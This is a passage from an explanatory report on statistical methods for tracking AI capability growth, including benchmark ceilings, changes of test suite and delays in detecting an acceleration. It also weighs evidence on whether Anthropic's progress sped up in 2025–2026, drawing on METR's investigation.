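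The best method used a language model to compare transcripts in pairs. Over 16 models, its squared error was 5.3 times smaller than that of a baseline that used only scores. But the baseline was weak, because it gave every new model the average capability of the previous half-year's models and so assumed no progress. A line extended from earlier models would be a fairer baseline for trend tracking, and might have done much better.

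The method was also unreliable in some periods. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat the baseline in four of ten tests on past half-years, and it underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025. A tracker that relied on it could therefore miss a sudden improvement from a new kind of model. The method also needs the models' reasoning, which developers of closed models often withhold. Without the reasoning, its squared error rose about three- to fourfold in coding, cybersecurity and science.

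### Precision at the frontier

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a capability scale from 4,605 scores of 782 models to measure how the price of AI services changes at constant capability. The estimates were more precise for the strongest models than for the weakest. The median standard error fell from 0.187 for the weakest fifth of the models to 0.084 for the strongest fifth, mainly because developers and leaderboards test leading models on more benchmarks. Zhu had expected the strongest models to have the least precise estimates because so many tests are saturated.

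Both findings can be true, because the precision of a model's capability estimate depends on all its tests together. On a test with a given slope and number of questions, a score of 95% gives about a fifth as much information about capability as a score of 50%. Suppose an older model has four scores near 50%, and a leading model has four scores near 50% and eight at 95%. The leading model's standard error is about 15% smaller, even though two-thirds of its tests are nearly saturated. If it also scored 95% on the other four tests, its standard error would be about a third larger than the older model's. Estimates for leading models therefore stay precise only while some tests remain hard for them.

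Zhu's method also understates the loss of resolution near the ceiling. It converts each score to log odds, which makes the formula behind the index a straight line, and assumes noise with a standard deviation of 0.449 at every score. But on a 100-question test with a slope of 1, sampling error alone is about 0.75 at a score of 98%, so the method treats scores this high as more precise than they are.

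Epoch AI's published intervals are more consistent with a ceiling. GPT-5.5 Pro's interval extends 2.9 points below its score and 9.0 points above it, while GPT-5's extended 2.7 below and 6.3 above. We would expect a longer upper side if a model's results rule out low capabilities more firmly than high ones.

A small standard error also does not show that the scale itself is right. Zhu's scale relies on ten benchmarks that connect older models to newer ones. Of the nine that Zhu could test, six seemed to work differently for models from different years, possibly because newer models had seen the questions in training. Removing these six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998. But it roughly halved the estimated price difference between weaker and stronger models, and the estimated yearly fall in prices dropped from 0.89 to 0.38 on a natural-log scale. (The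 change was smaller, and could have been chance, under the method Zhu had chosen in advance.)

A growth rate is a distance on the scale divided by time, so agreement about rankings can't confirm it. In Zhu's case, dropping the six benchmarks had little effect on average progress. The models on sale improved by 1.55 standard deviations between January 2025 and July 2026 without them, compared with 1.48 with all ten.

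### When the test changes

Joining two versions of the same test raises the same problem. Costa compared the time horizons of seven models on METR's original suite with their horizons on Time Horizon 1.1. He fitted a line to the logarithms of the horizons. A slope of 1 would mean that every horizon changed by the same factor between suites. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390, so a doubling on the old suite corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Leaving out any one model gave slopes between 1.13 and 1.28.

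A change of test can thus look like a change of trend. If horizons grow by a steady 4x a year on the old suite, the same models' horizons grow by 4^1.206, or about 5.3x a year, on the new one. A tracker that switched from old values to new ones would show an acceleration at the switch, even though the models had kept improving at the same rate. This agrees with METR's own figures, since dividing the old suite's doubling time since 2024 (108.9 days) by 1.206 gives 90 days, close to the 88.6 that METR found with the new tasks.

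Changing suites can also make the level jump. GPT-5's horizon was 55% higher on the new suite, or 0.19 in log units. If a tracker kept GPT-5's old value and measured the next model only on the new suite, a similar jump would add about four months' worth of growth at a slope of 0.6. A running maximum might then show a new record for a model no better than GPT-5.

Seven models are too few to rule out smaller distortions. Costa calculated that a comparison like this has an 80% chance of detecting that the slope differs from 1 only if it differs by about 25%. A difference that large would turn growth of 4x a year into 5.7x. Detecting a 10% difference with the same reliability would take about 31 shared models.

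Costa also compared MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with its harder successor MMLU-Pro, using six models that had taken both. The slope depended on the scale he used for the scores:

| Scale | Slope |
|---|---|
| Log odds | 0.976 |
| Probit (based on the normal curve) | 1.043 |
| Plain percentages | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of the percentage | 1.984 |

On the log-odds scale, the two tests seem to differ only by a constant shift, as the index's formula predicts for benchmarks with equal slopes. But the 95% interval runs from 0.793 to 1.159, so the slopes could also differ by 15 or 20%. MMLU-Pro has more answer options and requires more reasoning, so the two tests may not measure quite the same ability.

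The mix of tests in an index can change in the same way. Epoch AI found that the index's best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. More than half of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list came out in that month or later, and many of them test coding, computer use or multi-step reasoning. If models improved faster in those areas than in general knowledge, giving those areas more weight at the top of the scale would steepen the trend. The new tests probably don't explain all of the acceleration, because Epoch AI also found that METR's time horizons, which don't use these benchmarks, began to grow 40% faster in October 2024.

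When a test changes, the safest approach is to measure many of the same models on both versions and calculate growth only from values on one version. Costa recommends choosing the shared models from across the range of scores on the old version. Models with widely spread scores determine the slope between two tests much better than the same number of similar models, so fewer are needed.

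## How soon a tracker can detect a change of pace

Even on a single, unchanged scale, a tracker detects a change of pace late. Individual models scatter around the trend, so for the first few months after a real acceleration, the new models look as if they fall slightly above the old trend by chance. The delay depends on the scatter, the number of releases, the size of the change and the headroom.

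### Jumps and bends

A trend can change through a one-time jump or a bend. A jump raises every later model by the same amount and leaves the slope unchanged. A bend changes the slope, so the gap from the old line keeps growing. If the slope rises from 0.6 to 1.2 a year, the trend is 0.15 above the old line after three months and 0.6 above it after a year.

A jump and an upward bend in the trend look alike at first but lead to different forecasts. On a trend of 0.6 a year, a one-time jump of 0.3 brings every later level forward by six months, while a bend brings each later level forward by more than the one before it.

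A false alarm is a signal that the pace has changed when it hasn't. Power is the chance that a test detects a real change of a given size by a given date, and delay is the time from the change to the signal. Lowering the threshold for a signal shortens the delay and increases the power, but also produces more false alarms. If the threshold is two standard errors above the old slope, a single test gives a false alarm 2.3% of the time. A tracker that repeats the test after each of eight releases has roughly a one in ten chance of at least one false alarm.

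### A rule of thumb for the delay

Suppose the trend bends at a known date and from a known level. The new line must then pass through a known point, and only its slope is uncertain. The earlier formula for the slope's standard error still applies, with times now measured from the bend instead of from the average date. With evenly spaced releases, the sum of the squared times after *T* years is about (releases per year) × *T*³/3, which gives

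standard error ≈ scatter × √(3 / (releases per year × *T*³))

With a scatter of 0.2 and eight releases a year, a rise in the slope from 0.6 to 1.2 log units a year equals two standard errors after about 0.55 years. By then, the new trend has risen by 1.2 × 0.55 = 0.66 log units, so the test needs at least that much headroom. The power is still only 50%, because the estimated slope is as likely to fall below the two-standard-error threshold as above it. Reaching 80% power takes about 0.7 years and 0.83 log units of headroom.

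Time matters more than the number of models, because later models lie further from the old trend line. Doubling the number of releases shortens the time to detection by only 21%, while halving the scatter shortens it by 37%.

The rule optimistically assumes that the analyst knows there was no jump. After 0.55 years, a one-time jump of 0.22 would produce the same estimated slope as the bend to 1.2. To rule out a jump, the analyst has to estimate the new level as well as the new slope, which doubles the standard error. This increases the wait to 0.87 years and the headroom to 1.05 units. Alternatively, the analyst can keep the simpler fit and wait longer. After two years, the jump would add only 0.17 to the fitted slope, while the bend would still add 0.6.

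An unknown break date also makes detection slower. The analyst has to try many dates, and each adds a chance of mistaking a few randomly high values for a break. If the analyst has to raise the threshold from two standard errors to three to keep false alarms rare, the wait grows from 0.55 years to 0.72. The date and the slope are hard to separate, since the same high recent values could come from a small change in slope a year ago or a large one last month.

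### When the ceiling comes first

With only 0.3 log units of headroom, the trend reaches the ceiling three months after the bend, when the standard error is still almost 1.0. A faster rise produces a clearer signal but also reaches the ceiling sooner, so detecting a large acceleration requires almost as much headroom as detecting a small one.

| Slope after the bend | Growth per year | Wait for two standard errors | Headroom needed |
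|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8x | 10 months | 0.79 |
| 1.2 | 16x | 7 months | 0.66 |
| 1.8 | 63x | 4 months | 0.62 |
| 2.4 | 250x | 3 months | 0.63 |

The last rows are rough because they rest on only two or three models. If the slope falls from 0.6 to zero, detection also takes 0.55 years, but the trend needs no headroom. A test near its ceiling can therefore still show that progress has stopped, even when it has too little headroom to show a doubling of pace.

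The date when models cross the ceiling still gives some evidence of the pace. The line takes three months to rise the 0.3 to the ceiling on the faster trend and six months on the old one. Suppose the models released 3, 4.5 and 6 months after the bend all score above the ceiling. With a scatter of 0.2, the chance of this is 36% on the faster trend and 4% on the old one, so the three readings are nine times as likely on the faster trend. Later readings add little, because a year after the bend a model on the old trend would also exceed the ceiling 93% of the time. The crossing date therefore shows only the average pace up to the crossing.

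In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was only 0.12 log units below the limit of METR's suite. A trend doubling every two months would have covered that distance in less than a month. Lee concluded at the time that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

### Simulated accelerations

A capability index has more headroom, and Ho and colleagues tested how quickly theirs would reveal an acceleration. They simulated models whose capability rose at a constant rate and then faster, along with benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily. They generated benchmark scores from these simulations, and their method estimated the models' capabilities from the scores alone. It then fitted two joined lines to the estimates for frontier models, including the date where the lines met, and signalled an acceleration if the ratio of the later slope to the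 earlier one exceeded a threshold.

The method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months when noise was moderate and every model accelerated. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

The effect of noise in the simulations closely matches the rule of thumb, in which the delay grows with the noise to the power 2/3, so eight times as much noise should make the delay four times as long. The rule also predicts a much shorter delay for larger accelerations, but in the simulations a fourfold acceleration was detected only slightly sooner than a twofold or eightfold one. One reason may be that no method can respond before the next models come out. Another may be that the simulated benchmarks had too little headroom, since they kept getting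 harder at the old pace while the models sped up.

The simulated delays are also much shorter than the rule's seven months, largely because the method allows many more false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. A single test with a 38% false-alarm rate requires a signal of only 0.3 standard errors. With that threshold, the rule of thumb gives a delay of about two months. This matches the simulated delays only approximately, because the simulations may not have the same scatter or number of releases as the invented example.

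At that rate, most alarms could be false. If one period in ten contains a real acceleration and the method catches 90% of them, a hundred periods would produce nine correct alarms and 34 false ones. Ho and colleagues recommend the method for flagging possible accelerations that analysts then investigate with other evidence.

On real data, the method put the break in April 2024. The index rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and by 0.689 a year after it, a slope ratio of 1.95. Ho and colleagues had set a threshold of 2, so by their rule the method just missed detecting an acceleration. They note that METR's time horizons show a similar change, with the doubling time falling from seven months to four in 2024. However, according to *METR Time Horizons*, METR first suggested this change on the basis of six data points.

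The likely cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 several months after the estimated break. A fitted line that can bend but cannot jump may start to rise too early when a group of later values is high, so the estimated date may not be the date of the cause. Epoch AI's later analysis, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), compared how well several curves predicted data left out of the fit on four capability measures. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of an acceleration, which Epoch AI also attributes to reasoning models.

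### Four curves through the same horizons

A change of pace can also be gradual, with no break date. The forum analysis *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* allowed for this by fitting the four curves described earlier, which matched METR's data about equally well. It estimated task difficulty, model ability and the growth of ability together, rather than estimating each model's horizon first and then fitting a trend. It used Bayesian statistics, in which the analyst starts from a range of plausible values and narrows it using the data.

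The four curves were a straight line, which means steady exponential growth in the horizon; a quadratic, which accelerates; a power law, which can grow steadily or accelerate; and an S-shaped curve, which levels off. The table gives their forecasts for the 50% horizon, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Curve | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028–May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031–October 2033) |
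| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027–January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028–January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027–October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028–March 2032) |
| S-shaped | almost never | almost never |

The straight line and the quadratic reach the first threshold ten months apart and the second two and a half years apart. A model reaching a one-month horizon before March 2028 would count against the straight line, but one reaching it later in 2028 would fit either. To measure a horizon that long, METR would need tasks far longer than those in Time Horizon 1.1, such as the ones it added in November 2026.

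The analysis also included a curve on which ability becomes infinite at a finite date, but the data did not change the estimate of that date implied by the analyst's initial assumptions. The intervals in the table are too narrow because the calculation treats the human working times as exact.

This result does not contradict Epoch AI's finding, because the main analysis used only the re-measured models in Time Horizon 1.1, most of which came out after the change that Epoch AI detected. When the forum author added the older models, a kink appeared that none of the smooth curves fit well. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that he would expect a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law to fit best over the whole period since 2019. So there is good evidence that the pace changed in 2024, but the horizons alone do not show whether it has kept changing since.

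### Anthropic's slope ratios

The most disputed change of pace concerns Anthropic alone. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the company's tests of the model, introduced the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Anthropic then fitted two joined lines to its own models' scores, leaving out any model that did not advance its frontier, and divided the later slope by the earlier one.

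Anthropic repeated the fit with the break at each of the three previous models, and the slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. Anthropic warned that few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, that a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could change the score, and that the bend might not continue with later models.

A single high-scoring model can account for this whole range. Anthropic later reported that a line through eight frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rose by 13.6 points a year and that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress at the old rate. If the extra points built up over six months, the slope ratio is 1 + 5.8/(13.6 × 0.5), or 1.85. If they built up over seven weeks, it is about 4.2. The calculation ignores the models in between, but it shows why the same score gives a higher ratio when the break date is later.

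Anthropic also checked whether its method reports bends too often. It refitted the index at each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model would have appeared to bend the trend. Outsiders could not repeat this test because Anthropic published the scores only as a plot, so abstatisticalconsulting had to read the values off the image for *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*.

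Others thought that one model was too little evidence. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, called Mythos Preview a single data point that might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic could not sustain. Marcus cited a chart by Ramez Naam, who writes about technology trends, in which the model was not far above the trend on the ECI. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only one point above Anthropic's old line. That is weaker evidence against an acceleration than it seems, because Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview and so was not part of the company's frontier.

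### METR's investigation

METR had far more data when it reported its slope ratio of 1.9 in November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff worked with Anthropic's internal records. According to the blog thezvi, which quotes the report at length, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 key staff.

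The break date was October 2025, so METR had about a year of data after it. That is longer than the rule of thumb requires for detecting a doubling of pace, which is about 0.7 years even for a single developer that advances its own frontier only four times a year. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

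The Indian Express reports that METR's estimate included three recent unreleased models, called Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a ratio of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it added data from new models that Anthropic had not released. Public data omits these models, so anyone relying on it will estimate too low a slope for the recent period.

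The difference between ratios of 1.7 and 1.9 is still small. At 13.6 points a year, it amounts to less than three points after twelve months, and both ratios are inside METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The choice of dates also matters when an analyst adds models that have no release date. If the analyst dates older models by their release and the newest by the end of training, the newest appear too early relative to the others, which makes the slope too steep.

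METR's overall judgement was less precise than the interval. It put the current pace on well-specified tasks at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but said that 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it, and its staff did not all agree. Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, notes that changing the method could move the estimate outside the 95% interval. METR also says the estimate might be too high because the AECI measures tasks that are easy to verify and because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate might be too low if further automation of research speeds up progress again.

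Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the exact causes of the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster. The slope ratio was not redacted, so the public has the estimate of pace without most of the evidence on what produced it.

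### One jump or a steeper trend

Judging from public models alone, thezvi considered it valid to read progress as having jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The slope ratio is weaker evidence against this reading than it seems. Suppose Anthropic's trend had stayed at 13.6 points a year except for a permanent jump of 5.8 points six months after October 2025. With evenly spaced models, a fit that assumed a bend in October 2025 would still give a ratio of about 1.5 a year later, which is the lower end of METR's interval.

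The scores of the latest models better distinguish a single jump from a lasting increase in slope. After a single jump, a frontier model in October 2026 should still be about 6 points above the old trend line. With a slope 1.9 times the old one, it should be about 12 points above. According to thezvi, Anthropic's internal models rule out the single jump because they continue to pull away from the old trend. This is the strongest evidence for a bend, but it depends on a few models that only Anthropic and METR could examine, scored mostly on private benchmarks. If Anthropic releases these models, outsiders can test whether the public index shows the same widening gap.

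One company's trend can also speed up because the company is catching up. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, accepts that the public record shows Anthropic accelerating but attributes much of this to the company closing the gap to the frontier. A developer that starts behind can improve faster than the field until it takes the lead, without any change in the field's rate. Comparing Anthropic's models with the highest score from any developer would help separate catching up from faster progress across the field.

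### Evidence from companies' own tasks

Naam's main objection is that benchmark trends do not describe real research work. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published AI success rates on internal company tasks, grouped by task length. From these figures, Naam calculates that models reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. Horizons inferred from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

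Part of this gap arises because METR defines task length as the time a generally skilled person new to the problem would need. An expert inside the company may be up to ten times faster. Naam acknowledges this but notes that the gap is much more than tenfold.

A gap between the inferred and real horizons does not show whether the pace has changed. If the inferred horizon is always 33 times the real one, both grow at the same percentage rate. Naam's stronger point is that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict, so the gap was widening.

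This counts against the idea that a faster benchmark trend means equally faster progress on real work. It is weaker evidence against METR's finding, because it covers four months at a different company. The tasks also aren't fixed, so if researchers give harder problems to better models, the success rate at a given task length can stay flat while the models improve. Naam makes little use of Anthropic's data because the company has not published figures in comparable detail, and he calls the redactions in METR's report irresponsible.

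### Pace and cause

A bend shows that capability rose faster but does not show why. When Anthropic reported the bend at Mythos Preview, it concluded that AI had not caused a doubling of progress. It gave four reasons:

- The people responsible for the main advances said that they had made them without significant AI help.
- The slope reflected work done with earlier models, so it could not show what Mythos Preview itself contributed.
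- Staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also depends on compute for experiments, and Anthropic estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast as a result.
- Early claims that the model had made major discoveries by itself turned out to be exaggerated.

By October, METR had reached a different conclusion about the acceleration as a whole. Infobae reports that METR estimated, with a great deal of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which weakens Todd's explanation, but it thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. The acceleration may therefore have started for different reasons than those driving it now, even though a single slope covers both periods.

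Productivity surveys are a poor guide to the size of the effect. Staff with access to the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, but METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions what even the earlier fourfold figure meant. Taken literally, it would be equivalent to every technical employee working four times as many hours.

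Anthropic had estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed with Mythos Preview, or about 40x. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, a gain of 4x would speed up progress by 1.3x and a gain of 12x by 1.6x. Both figures are below METR's central estimate of the change in pace, so other causes may have contributed, unless Anthropic's formula understates the effect of AI.

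Kwa (2026) tried to estimate productivity from output instead. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He assumes that the new code is as useful per line as the old, and calculates that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Even if he is right, output per researcher is an input to progress, so the AECI slope has to be measured separately.

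Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. They did not establish how much came from AI. Their finding is compatible with METR's finding on training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. To separate these causes, an analyst would need records of each input over time, which METR saw but could not publish in full.

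The claims also use different reference points. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's ratio compares the current pace with the pace before October 2025, when researchers already used AI, so the two figures could differ and both be correct. METR did object to the public version of Anthropic's report, saying that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.
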